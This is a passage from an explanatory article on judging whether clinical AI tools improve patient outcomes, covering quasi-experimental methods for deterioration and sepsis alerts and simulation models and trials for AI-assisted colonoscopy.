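| Before-and-after comparison | Earlier patients at the same hospital | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed | Later patients were younger or less ill |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, extended forward | The trend would have continued | A similar jump at a date when nothing happened |
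| Difference-in-differences | The change at hospitals still without AI | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | The groups were already drifting apart |
| Regression discontinuity | Patients just below the alert threshold | Risk would rise smoothly through the threshold | Age or other illness also jumps there |
| Target trial emulation | Similar patients whose care differed | The records capture every important reason for the difference | An outcome the AI cannot affect also differs |

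### Automatic calls to a rapid response team

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) studied an alert that goes straight to the rapid response team at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the index uses 31 items from the health record and recalculates every 15 minutes. A score above 60 sends a message to the team's phones, unless the patient already has intensive or comfort care or has had a recent rapid response or sepsis alert.

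Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted death rate fell by 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from treating patients who were less ill. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

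The adjusted figure corresponds to a fall in deaths of about 3.3 percentage points, while calls rose by 12.2 points. If the extra calls explained the whole benefit, the team saved about one life for every four extra calls. That would be a very large effect for a bedside visit, but some of the benefit may have come from alerts bringing the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway.

Other changes could explain part of the fall. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospitals were still installing the Epic record system and were due to finish in October 2024.

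Deaths may also have been falling already. AONL's summary of a June 2024 article describes a 20% fall over two years. But the pilot began at one hospital in May 2023 and expanded to three more later that year, and the alerts went live across the system only in March 2024. If the 20% covers all the hospitals, much of the fall probably came before most of them had the alerts.

Another problem is that the score defines who is "high-risk". Nursing assessments feed into the score, so if nurses began to record signs of illness more thoroughly, a larger number of mildly ill patients could have crossed the threshold and lowered the group's death rate. Deaths in hospital can also fall because more dying patients move to a hospice, and a visit from a critical care team might prompt that move.

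Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and found that the Epic index was among the least accurate. If the New Jersey programme did save lives, the automatic call may matter more than the model that triggers it, and a hospital could probably get a similar benefit from another score.

### Separating an effect from a trend

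A steady trend can produce a result like New Jersey's even if the software has no effect. Suppose the death rate among high-risk patients falls by 0.3 percentage points every month for unrelated reasons. The average rate for the 12 months after a system starts will then be 3.6 points lower than for the 12 months before (12 × 0.3).

An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting a line to the monthly results:

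outcome in month t = a + b·t + c·(1 if the system is on) + d·(months since it started)

Here a is the starting level and b is the existing trend. The system's effect appears in c, an immediate jump, and d, a change in slope. In the example, b is −0.3, and c and d are both zero.

Taj and colleagues describe a study that used a similar approach to assess a sepsis model. The investigators forecast what deaths would have been without the model, allowing for case mix, patient numbers, season and the existing trend, and reported a 17% relative reduction in deaths. This kind of forecast accounts for a gradual trend, but not for the effect of another sepsis project that starts in the same month.

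The method also needs many months of data, with enough events in each month. Training may change care before the official start, and clinicians may take months to adopt the system, so any jump in outcomes is often spread out over time. The evaluator can leave out the weeks around the start, provided they write this into the protocol before anyone looks at the results.

### The pneumonia study in Utah

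*A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) studied ePNa in the emergency departments of 16 community hospitals. The tool gives doctors recommendations on diagnosis, tests, antibiotics and whether to admit the patient. It mainly applies published guidelines and risk scores, so the study is weaker evidence about newer AI than its frequent appearance in AI reviews might suggest.

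Six groups of hospitals started using the tool at two-month intervals from December 2017. Investigators in a stepped-wedge trial usually randomise the order in which groups start, but here they did not. They grouped neighbouring hospitals that shared clinicians, and gave priority to hospitals that had been the comparison group in an earlier study. That study had found fewer deaths with the tool, and the investigators had promised those hospitals an early start.

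The main analysis covered 6,848 patients. The adjusted odds ratio for death within 30 days was 0.62 (95% CI 0.49 to 0.79). But the patients had changed too:

| | Before (4,536 patients) | After (2,312 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 68 | 63 |
| Chronic heart disease | 35% | 27% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 31% | 23% |
| Average risk of death predicted by a severity score | 7% | 4% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 8.6% | 4.8% |

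Dean and colleagues calculated that the change in patient mix should have lowered mortality from 7.8% to 6.4%. That explains 1.4 percentage points of the 3.8-point fall. The other 2.4 points could be due to the tool or to something nobody measured.

Adjusting for the severity score in the table gives a less favourable result. Observed deaths were about 1.2 times the number the score predicted in both periods (8.6/7 and 4.8/4), so by this measure milder illness explains nearly all of the fall in mortality. This check is rough because the published percentages are rounded and the score leaves out chronic illnesses, which the investigators' model included. Still, an evaluator should be uneasy when two reasonable adjustments disagree this much.

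The best evidence against a slow background trend comes from a shorter comparison. When Dean and colleagues used only the six months on either side of each start, the odds ratio was almost unchanged at 0.64 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.93). A gradual trend should have produced a smaller difference over the shorter period. They also tried an interrupted time series, but 501 deaths were too few for a reliable model.

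For most of 2018, the staggered start allows comparisons within the same month between hospitals that had the tool and hospitals still waiting for it. The published model does not make full use of these comparisons. It has a term for season but none for the calendar month or year, so its estimate comes mostly from comparing each group of hospitals before and after it got the tool.

The changes in care seem too small to explain the 2.4-point fall in deaths. Antibiotic prescriptions that matched the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and patients received their first dose about nine minutes sooner. If better prescribing were responsible for the whole fall, it would have saved one life for every three additional correct prescriptions. Advice on where to treat patients may also have contributed. The share of patients sent home rose from 29.2% to 46.9%, with no significant increase in deaths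 among them. The investigators used death certificates, so they would have counted patients who died at home.

*AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a 2026 review that found only three systems in live use to assess, rates the study at moderate risk of bias. The tool may well have saved lives, but the estimate of 38% lower odds is probably too high. A trial registration reproduced by Tundra Space describes a test of the tool at another organisation's hospitals, with 6,917 patients and a planned end in June 2026. A similar result there would be much more persuasive than another analysis of the Utah data.

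### Hospitals that start at different times

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at hospitals without the system from the change at hospitals that adopt it:

effect = (after − before at adopting hospitals) − (after − before at other hospitals)

Permanent differences between the hospitals cancel out, and so does any trend they share. The method fails if the hospitals that adopted the tool were already improving faster than the others, as early adopters often are.

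*Clinical Impact of the BIOFIRE® FILMARRAY® Pneumonia Panel* used this approach to study a laboratory test introduced in American veterans' hospitals. Among patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia, early appropriate treatment became 14% more common (95% CI 4% to 25%). The ratio for death within 30 days was 0.88, but its interval (0.76 to 1.02) included 1, so the better treatment had no proven effect on survival.

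When hospitals start on different dates, a common form of the analysis can give the wrong answer because it compares hospitals that are just starting to use the system with hospitals that already have it. For example, mortality might be 10% without AI, and the AI might lower it by 1 percentage point in its first year of use and by 3 percentage points in its second.

| Mortality | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
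|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospitals (start in year 2) | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Late hospitals (start in year 3) | 10% | 10% | 9% |

From year 1 to year 2, mortality falls by 1 point in the early hospitals and does not change in the late ones, which gives the correct effect of −1. From year 2 to year 3, the late hospitals start using the AI and their mortality falls by 1 point, but mortality in the early hospitals falls by 2. Subtracting the early hospitals' change from the late hospitals' change now gives −1 − (−2) = +1, as if the AI had raised mortality. The evaluator can avoid this error by comparing each new adopter only with hospitals that have not yet started using the AI.

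Such a comparison would be possible in New Jersey for the months between May 2023 and March 2024. It would depend on four early hospitals, one of them the system's flagship, so differences between hospitals would still be a serious concern.

### A worked example at an alert threshold

Suppose that software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 65. A patient who scores 64.9 is almost as ill as one who scores 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes for patients just below and just above the threshold. If outcomes jump at 65, and nothing else changes there, the alert is the likely cause.

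The figures below are invented, with 250 patients in each band:

| Score | Alert sent | Patients who deteriorate seriously |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to under 60 | No | 24% |
| 60 to under 65 | No | 29% |
| 65 to under 70 | Yes | 26% |
| 70 to under 75 | Yes | 31% |

Comparing everyone who triggered an alert (28.5%) with everyone who did not (26.5%) would make the alert look harmful, because patients with higher scores are more ill. The evaluator instead estimates the risk at exactly 65 from each side:

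1. Below the threshold, risk rises by 5 points per band, or 1 point for each point of score. The middle of the nearest band is 62.5, so the risk at 65 without an alert is 29 + 2.5 = 31.5%.
2. Above the threshold, the slope is the same. The middle of the nearest band is 67.5, so the risk at 65 with an alert is 26 − 2.5 = 23.5%.
3. The effect is 23.5 − 31.5 = −8 points.

A real analysis would use each patient's exact score and check that the result holds for narrower and wider ranges. It would also need many patients. The 95% confidence interval here runs from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Randomising patients at this level of risk would give the same precision with about a fifth as many.

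Rules like those in New Jersey will prevent alerts for some patients above the threshold. If the share of patients with an alert jumps from 0% to 80% at the threshold, the effect among patients whose alerts go out is −8/0.8 = −10 points. This holds only if crossing the threshold changes nothing except the alert.

The result applies to patients with scores near 65. It is not evidence of the same benefit at 90, where clinicians probably already know the patient is in danger, or at 40, where most alerts would be false alarms.

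### What the method found at one hospital

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied regression discontinuity to the same Epic score on four general medicine units at an academic hospital. The alert threshold was 65, according to *The Hospitalist*. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow a shared plan. Of 9,938 patients admitted over 22 months, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold for the main analysis.

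The investigators counted rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients with any of these by 10.4 percentage points (95% CI 0.8 to 20.1). The interval is wide, ranging from about one patient in 125 to one in five. The measured patient characteristics did not jump at the threshold, which supports the method's main assumption.

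This is stronger evidence about the alert than a before-and-after comparison of the same size, but weaker evidence about health. A rapid response call counted as a bad outcome here, whereas the New Jersey system was meant to increase such calls. If the alert led a nurse and doctor to meet at the bedside, they may not have needed to call the team. The evaluator would have to look at deaths and cardiac arrests separately to tell whether patients were healthier or staff were summoning help in a different way.

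### When clinicians can see the raw score

The comparison can still be useful when clinicians see the score, but it measures something different. At a 700-bed hospital studied by Fletcher, Stadler and colleagues (2023), bedside clinicians could see patients' risk scores, and specially trained nurses also called when a patient's risk rose. If a hospital like this made calls above a fixed threshold, such as 65, a jump in outcomes there would measure only the added effect of the call, because bedside nurses could already see the score. If they treated a score of 64 as seriously as 66, there might be no jump, even if showing the score saved lives on both sides of the threshold.

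Visible scores spoil the method in two situations:

- **Clinicians use the same threshold for something else.** In New Jersey, the patient's colour code changes from yellow to red at about the score that triggers the message. A jump there could come from the colour, the message or both.
- **Clinicians can influence the score.** A nurse who sees 64 may repeat a blood pressure reading to trigger the alert, or to avoid it. Patients just above and just below the threshold then differ in how worried their nurse was. An unusual pile-up of patients on one side is a warning sign.

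Repeated scoring creates a similar problem even when the score is hidden. If the evaluator uses each patient's highest score, successful treatment after an alert may stop a score at 67 that would otherwise have reached 80. The group just above the threshold then includes patients who were more ill than their scores suggest. Using the first score within a few points of the threshold is safer. Some patients just below the threshold will cross it later and trigger an alert, so the evaluator should expect a smaller jump at the threshold and record how many patients crossed it later.

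### Clinicians who respond quickly

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine learning alert for sepsis, at five hospitals. They compared patients according to whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, confirmation within that time was associated with mortality 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% CI 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

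All these patients were in hospitals that had the software, so the study compared quick responses with slower ones rather than AI with no AI. The speed of response was also not random. Taj and colleagues point out that clinicians may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill or clearly infected, or when the ward has enough staff.

To illustrate what staffing alone could do, suppose that 15% of patients die on well-staffed shifts and 20% on short-staffed ones, and that a quick response to the alert makes no difference.

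| Per 1,000 patients | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 420 patients, 63 deaths | 180 patients, 27 deaths |
| Short-staffed shifts | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 280 patients, 56 deaths |
| All shifts | 540 patients, 87 deaths (16.1%) | 460 patients, 83 deaths (18.0%) |

Quick responses seem to save 1.9 lives per 100 patients, more than half the difference reported for TREWS. Roy Adams told Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, and that conditions such as staffing had little influence on how clinicians responded. If so, those conditions caused little bias. Differences that a clinician notices at the bedside but never records are harder to rule out. They could bias the result in either direction. For example, an obviously ill patient may get a faster response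 and still be more likely to die.

### Writing down the trial that nobody ran

Target trial emulation makes such problems easier to see. The evaluator first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies each part as closely as the health records allow. For quick responses to a sepsis alert, it might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Randomised trial | Copy from health records |
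|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults with a first alert and no antibiotics yet | The same, using only facts recorded before the alert |
| Options compared | Review within three hours, or later | Times of clinicians' responses |
| Allocation | By chance | Treated as chance among patients with similar illness, ward, staffing and time of day |
| Start of follow-up | The moment of the alert | The same moment for everyone |
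| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Death registry |

The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients die within the first three hours, before anyone responds. If the evaluator sorts patients by whether they eventually received a quick response, all 10 go into the slow group. With 500 patients in each group, these deaths add 2 percentage points to the slow group's mortality, even though clinicians still had time to respond quickly when these patients died.

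One solution is to enter each patient in the analysis twice, once under each option. The evaluator stops following a copy when the patient's care no longer matches that copy's option, and gives extra weight to similar patients who remain. If a patient dies after one hour without a response, their care still matched both options, so the death counts under both.

Even a perfect copy of this trial would show only whether quick responses help. To estimate the effect of having the software, the evaluator needs patients who went without it for reasons unrelated to their health. Patients treated while the software was down may qualify, if the hospital logs when the software is working, as Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend. But a failure that also takes down the rest of the record system would make care worse in other ways.

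### Sepsis alerts since TREWS

Later reviews disagree on how far to trust studies like this. Taj and colleagues rate the TREWS study at serious risk of bias because of differences between quick and slow responders. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found that alert systems were associated with fewer deaths and faster treatment, and rated 16 of its 22 studies at low risk of bias. That rating seems generous, since on the usual scale for non-randomised studies "low" means about as trustworthy as a good randomised trial. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with unfavourable results for time to antibiotics had gone unpublished, but no such signs for deaths.

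Success with one sepsis model is also weak evidence that another will work. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial model in 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Investigators still compare patients by how clinicians responded to an alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients whose condition triggered an alert. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and the investigators called the other 1,497 "usual care". About 15 patients (1.06%) in the first group had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 (2.07%) in the second.

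The two figures come from different patients over the same year, although the abstract describes the difference as a decrease. The whole difference is about 16 cardiac arrests. Under this definition, any patient who had an arrest after the alert but before a clinician could reassess them would fall into the usual care group. An evaluator would need the time of each arrest to know how much of the difference these early arrests explain.

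### Tests to run before believing the result

1. **Check an outcome the AI should not affect.** For a pneumonia tool, this could be deaths after hip fracture at the same hospitals. If the odds ratio is 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.85 for hip fracture, general improvements may explain part of the benefit. Dividing one by the other gives a rough corrected figure of 0.73.
2. **Plot at least a year of monthly results before the start.** Then repeat the analysis with a false start date six months early, using only data from before the real one. An "effect" at the false date means that the method is picking up a trend.
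3. **Count the patients who qualify.** Suppose that 86 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die. If the tool leads doctors to record pneumonia in 300 milder cases, of whom 3 die, mortality falls from 8.6% to 6.8% (89/1,300) without saving anyone. A rise in diagnoses or alerts per 1,000 admissions is the warning sign, and deaths among all emergency patients are a useful second measure.
4. **Compare case mix in both periods.** Age, other illnesses and predicted risk should be similar. The evaluator should adjust in at least two ways, using measurements that staff recorded in the same manner throughout. A new record system can make patients look more or less ill overnight.
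5. **Count deaths wherever they happen.** A fixed period such as 30 days prevents earlier discharge or more hospice transfers from looking like better survival.
6. **List every other change, with dates.** Training, new staff, other alerts and new record systems all belong on the list. If one began in the same month at every hospital, no statistical adjustment can separate its effect from the AI's.
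7. **Compare the benefit with the change in care.** If the estimate implies that every third or fourth extra action saved a life, the evaluator should look for another cause before crediting the software.

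## Projecting effects over decades with simulation models

Even a convincing study of a rollout covers only a few years, but an adenoma that a doctor removes today might otherwise have become a cancer in the 2040s. Researchers estimate these later effects with microsimulation. A computer program simulates many imaginary people's lives year by year, using random draws to determine who falls ill. The researchers run it with and without the AI and compare the number of cancers. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026) lists seven such models of AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy.

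### How a simulated life unfolds

*Optimizing colonoscopy‐based colorectal cancer screening by low‐barrier, low‐threshold pretesting* describes a German model of the usual kind. With follow-up visits added, the steps are:

1. Each person starts with no adenoma, a low-risk adenoma, a high-risk adenoma or a cancer that nobody has found yet.
2. Each year, chance decides who moves to the next state. If high-risk adenomas have a 3% yearly chance of becoming cancer, about three in every hundred people with one move on.
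3. In a screening year, colonoscopy finds a share of the adenomas. The doctor removes them, and those people return to the "no adenoma" state.
4. Some of them come back early for further colonoscopies (surveillance), depending on what the doctor found.
5. People with cancer survive or die of it, depending on its stage. Anyone can die of something else.

The AI acts at step 3. Suppose 1,000 people each have an adenoma, and 50 of these adenomas would become cancer within 20 years. Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas, so 13 of the 50 cancers would still occur. If AI halves the miss rate, 6.5 would occur. This assumes that missed adenomas are as dangerous as detected ones, and much of the disagreement about these models is about that assumption.

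### Where the inputs come from

Areia, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, simulated 100,000 Americans from age 50 to 100, with a colonoscopy every ten years until 80. Their main inputs were:

| Input | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers without screening | US registry data from 1994, before colonoscopy screening was widespread | About 6% of people after age 50 |
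| Cancers that appear after a screening colonoscopy | One large series of patients | 42 in 188,788 person-years |
| Adenoma detection rate without AI | Published rates | 28% |
| Effect of AI on that rate | Six randomised trials, 4,354 patients | 1.44 times as high, so 40% |
| Attendance | US screening data | 60% |

Nobody can directly observe how often adenomas turn into cancer, because doctors remove the ones they find. Researchers therefore adjust the yearly probabilities until the simulated cancers match the registry. This constrains the total number of cancers much more than it constrains which adenomas they came from. A model in which small adenomas are fairly dangerous and one in which large adenomas carry nearly all the risk could both match the registry, but they would produce very different estimates of the effect of AI that mainly finds small adenomas.

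### The link from detection to cancer

The evidence that a higher detection rate prevents cancer comes mainly from *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (Corley and colleagues, 2014). *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study, which covered 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists with detection rates from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth for detection had a 48% lower risk of interval cancer than patients whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point of detection was associated with a 3% lower risk.

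If that relationship also holds for AI, a rise from 28% to 40% would lower the risk by about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²). Areia and colleagues' simulation gives 29% fewer cancers when everyone attends, and they cite the similarity as support. The similarity shows that the model is consistent with the older study, but not that AI has the same effect as a better doctor. They say that in their model, an average doctor with AI has about the same detection rate as the top fifth of doctors without it.

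According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), clinical experts who advised NICE doubted that a high detection rate achieved with AI is equivalent to one achieved through a doctor's own skill. They argued that doctors with high detection rates probably have better technique and so see more of the bowel wall. Software can only mark what the camera shows, so a skilled doctor may find dangerous growths behind folds that AI could not flag for a doctor who never brings them into view. This is a strong objection, and data on doctors working without AI cannot answer it.

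### The published projections

Areia and colleagues projected that, at 60% screening attendance, adding AI would result in 7,194 fewer cancers and 2,089 fewer deaths a year in the United States. These figures describe a population that has already had decades of AI-assisted screening, so a health service is unlikely to see them soon after buying the software. The model also simulated 29,342 deaths a year without AI, well below the actual figure of about 50,000. Areia and colleagues attribute the gap partly to lower attendance and poorer colonoscopy in the past. Several of them have worked as consultants for companies that make endoscopy equipment or AI.

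According to Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas's summary, Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023) projected 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 Americans over a lifetime. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (usually cited under the name Halvorsen), projected only ten years ahead. For 100,000 Europeans in their sixties who had one screening colonoscopy, they projected 824 cancers without AI and 713 with it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 430 fewer cancers with AI to about 210 more. They graded the certainty of all their results as low.

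The projections are easier to compare per 10,000 people:

| Model | Screening | Period | Fewer cancers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areia and colleagues, 60% attend | Colonoscopy every 10 years from 50 | To age 100 | 28 |
| Areia and colleagues, everyone attends | The same | To age 100 | 46 |
| Thiruvengadam and colleagues | Colonoscopy every 10 years from 45 | To age 100 or death | 79 |
| Hassan and colleagues | One colonoscopy in their sixties | 10 years | 11 |
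| Hassan and colleagues | Colonoscopy after a stool test | 10 years | 5 |

A Japanese model by Sekiguchi and colleagues (2023), also of screening that starts with a stool test, gives about 4 fewer cancers per 10,000.

Relative and absolute reductions are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a CORDIS report on the European project behind Areia and colleagues' model, gives the effect as "around 5% absolute reduction of colorectal cancer". That figure seems to come from the share of cancers that screening prevented in the model, which rose from 44.2% without AI to 48.9% with it. The absolute risk of cancer fell from 3.33% to 3.05%, or about 0.3 percentage points.

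### Why the projections differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the time horizon. Hassan and colleagues' figures amount to 13% fewer cancers within ten years, a larger relative fall than the 8% Areia and colleagues reported with 60% attendance. The absolute benefit is small, though, because few people in their sixties develop bowel cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy. A longer horizon captures more of the benefit but relies for longer on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Six researchers, including Hassan and Mori, worked on both papers, so the more cautious conclusion does not come from a rival group.

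The two teams also built their models differently. CORDIS's *Optimising colorectal cancer prevention* explains that the newer model takes the effect of screening on cancer from trials instead of using yearly probabilities of moving from adenoma to cancer. The researchers therefore didn't have to guess how fast adenomas grow, but they still had to assume how the additional detection would change the effect of screening, because no trial had measured cancers after AI-assisted colonoscopy.

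The assumed 44% increase in detection now looks too high. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a relative increase of 21%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials, reports increases of 15% to 26% for the three systems with the best evidence. Starting from 28%, a 21% increase adds about 6 percentage points instead of 12. Based on Corley and colleagues' relationship between detection and cancer risk, the risk would fall by about 16%, roughly half the original projection.

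When Thiruvengadam and colleagues modelled AI helping only doctors with detection rates below 25%, they still projected most of the reduction in cancers (67 of 79). *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* describes a Polish screening programme in which improved detection was associated with significantly fewer cancers only among doctors whose detection rates started below 26%. A department whose doctors already find adenomas in 45% of patients should therefore expect much less benefit than these models project for an average department.

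Hassan and colleagues projected that the share of people who need surveillance (follow-up) colonoscopies would rise from 26.5% to 32.8%. That is 6,366 more people per 100,000, or 57 for each cancer avoided. In Areia and colleagues' main analysis, surveillance colonoscopies instead fell from 13,402 to 12,406. They assumed that early removal would leave fewer high-risk adenomas to follow up later. They also assumed that anyone with only one or two small, low-risk adenomas would return to screening after ten years, so most of the additional adenomas found led to no extra visits. Hospitals that call these patients back sooner would not see this reduction.

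A study by Sinonquel and colleagues, described by Spadaccini and colleagues, suggests that the burden could be smaller than Hassan and colleagues projected. A second observer watched the AI's output while the doctor worked without it. The AI's additional findings changed the follow-up interval for only 2.3% of patients, but they raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

### If most of the extra adenomas are harmless

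How much patients benefit from removing tiny polyps matters more than any of these assumptions. In the meta-analysis of 44 trials, AI raised the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy from 0.78 to 0.98. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, rose only from 0.15 to 0.16, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of patients with at least one advanced adenoma rose by 16% (95% CI 2% to 32%), so the software may find some dangerous growths. But about 95% of the additional adenomas were not advanced, and one of NICE's experts estimated that a polyp smaller than 5 mm has less than a 0.1% chance of becoming cancer.

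Areia and colleagues' scenario of a single colonoscopy at 65 gives enough detail for a rough test. In the model, AI led to 5,720 more low-risk findings and 512 more high-risk ones per 100,000 people, and prevented 268 cancers by age 79, or one cancer for every 23 additional findings. The table shows how the benefit changes with the share of these findings that would have become cancer.

| Low-risk finds that would become cancer | High-risk finds that would become cancer | Cancers avoided per 100,000 |
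|---|---|---|
| Original projection | Original projection | 268 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 57 + 51 = 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 6 + 51 = 57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No additional high-risk finds | 6 |

The chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are assumptions for illustration. In the third row, the benefit is about a fifth of the original projection. Surveillance in this scenario rose by 2,275 colonoscopies, so avoiding one cancer would take about 40 extra surveillance colonoscopies instead of about 8. If AI also raises detection by 21% instead of 44%, the number of cancers avoided falls from 57 to about 27.

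This test is probably too strict, because some low-risk adenomas are larger than 5 mm and because AI may lead to the removal of additional adenomas from patients who already had one found, which the detection counts may not show. Even so, if low-risk finds have a 1 in 1,000 risk of becoming cancer, about half of the additional high-risk finds would have to become cancer by age 79 to produce the original 268.

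Areia and colleagues also simulated a related scenario in which AI found no more high-risk adenomas than doctors did alone. The saving fell from $57 to $22 per person, but AI still reduced the number of cancers. That result depends on how dangerous low-risk adenomas are in their model, so it does not resolve the doubt about tiny polyps.

### A check against a real colonoscopy trial

One part of these models can be compared with a randomised trial. Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg (2026), in *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*, report on a trial of 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, a third of whom were invited to a single colonoscopy. AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* notes that only 42% of those invited attended. Deaths from bowel cancer were 0.41% in the invited group and 0.47% in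 the uninvited group (ratio 0.88, 95% CI 0.68 to 1.08), according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Many experts had expected a larger effect. EMJ's *Colonoscopy* reports that policymakers had largely accepted estimates of at least 50% fewer cancers and deaths, and quotes a commentator who called for a "recalibration". But if the whole 19% fall in cancers occurred among the 42% who attended, and they started with average risk, their risk fell by about 45% (0.19/0.42). Areia and colleagues estimated a 36% reduction from a single colonoscopy without AI. The trial and the model differ in ages and follow-up, but the comparison gives no sign that the model overestimates how many cancers colonoscopy prevents. For deaths, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 29%, compared with 41% in the model, but the trial's confidence interval is too wide to tell whether that gap is real.

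The trial supports removing the adenomas that doctors find by themselves. It provides no evidence about the additional ones that only AI finds.

### What a simulation can settle

A simulation can show whether a claimed benefit is possible and which assumptions it depends on. In Thiruvengadam and colleagues' model, AI had to raise detection from 26% to at least 30% to be worth its price. A relative increase of 15%, the lowest of the three in the pooled trials, would almost reach that threshold (26% × 1.15 = 29.9%). A department that measures a rise to only 27% can conclude that the AI isn't worth its price, even on fairly generous assumptions about cancer. The models can also help a hospital plan surveillance, since the number of follow-up visits depends mostly on what doctors find and on local guidelines.

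Researchers cannot use a simulation to find out whether the additional adenomas were dangerous, because they have to supply that information themselves. Simulating ten million people instead of 100,000 would remove most of the random variation but would not reduce this uncertainty. A simulation also leaves out any change in the software or in doctors' unaided skill over the coming decades unless the researchers build it in. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas point out that many models hold the AI's performance constant. Simulation is weaker in this respect than the surrogate index, where researchers at least estimate the link between early and late outcomes from patients whose late outcomes are known.

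### What guideline panels concluded

Hassan and colleagues consulted an international panel, which was working in parallel, about which screening strategies and outcomes to model. The panel's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI detection. This means patients and doctors may still choose it if they would accept more follow-up in return for a small chance of avoiding cancer.

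NICE reached a different decision in March 2026. It allowed the National Health Service to use six systems for four years, on condition that the companies collect more evidence. Its assessors modelled nine systems, and all nine appeared cost-effective, but the differences were small and each system had only about a 50% probability of being cost-effective. The model also left out the additional surveillance caused by small polyps and the use of AI at later colonoscopies.

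The two bodies reached different decisions, but both accept that AI finds more adenomas and that its effect on cancer is uncertain. They disagree about what a health service should do until there is better evidence. NICE's approach is reasonable only if the companies collect that evidence, and NICE says it may withdraw the guidance if they do not. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes current guidance in general as making no definitive recommendation for or against routine use.

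### Trials that will count cancers

The main trial is ACCEPT, which assigns people in European and Japanese screening programmes to colonoscopy with or without AI. It began in November 2021 and had enrolled 10,000 of a planned total of about 220,000 people by April 2024 (University of Oslo, *Quality of cancer screening programmes*). The trial randomises days, so everyone examined at a clinic on the same day is in the same group (Clínic Barcelona, *Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for canCEr PrevenTion (ACCEPT)*). The long-term outcomes are new bowel cancers and deaths from them after ten years (OmicsDI, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*).

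A trial needs about 97,000 people per group, or 194,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.82% to 0.71% that Hassan and colleagues project. ACCEPT, with 220,000 people, would therefore be just large enough before any allowance for clustering. If the true benefit is half as big, it would need about 800,000. The projected effect is much smaller for colonoscopy after a stool test, and even several million people would not be enough to detect it.

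When AI use is randomised by day, the same doctors work with and without it, so any change in their unaided skill would affect the control group too. Control patients may also have AI at later colonoscopies, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

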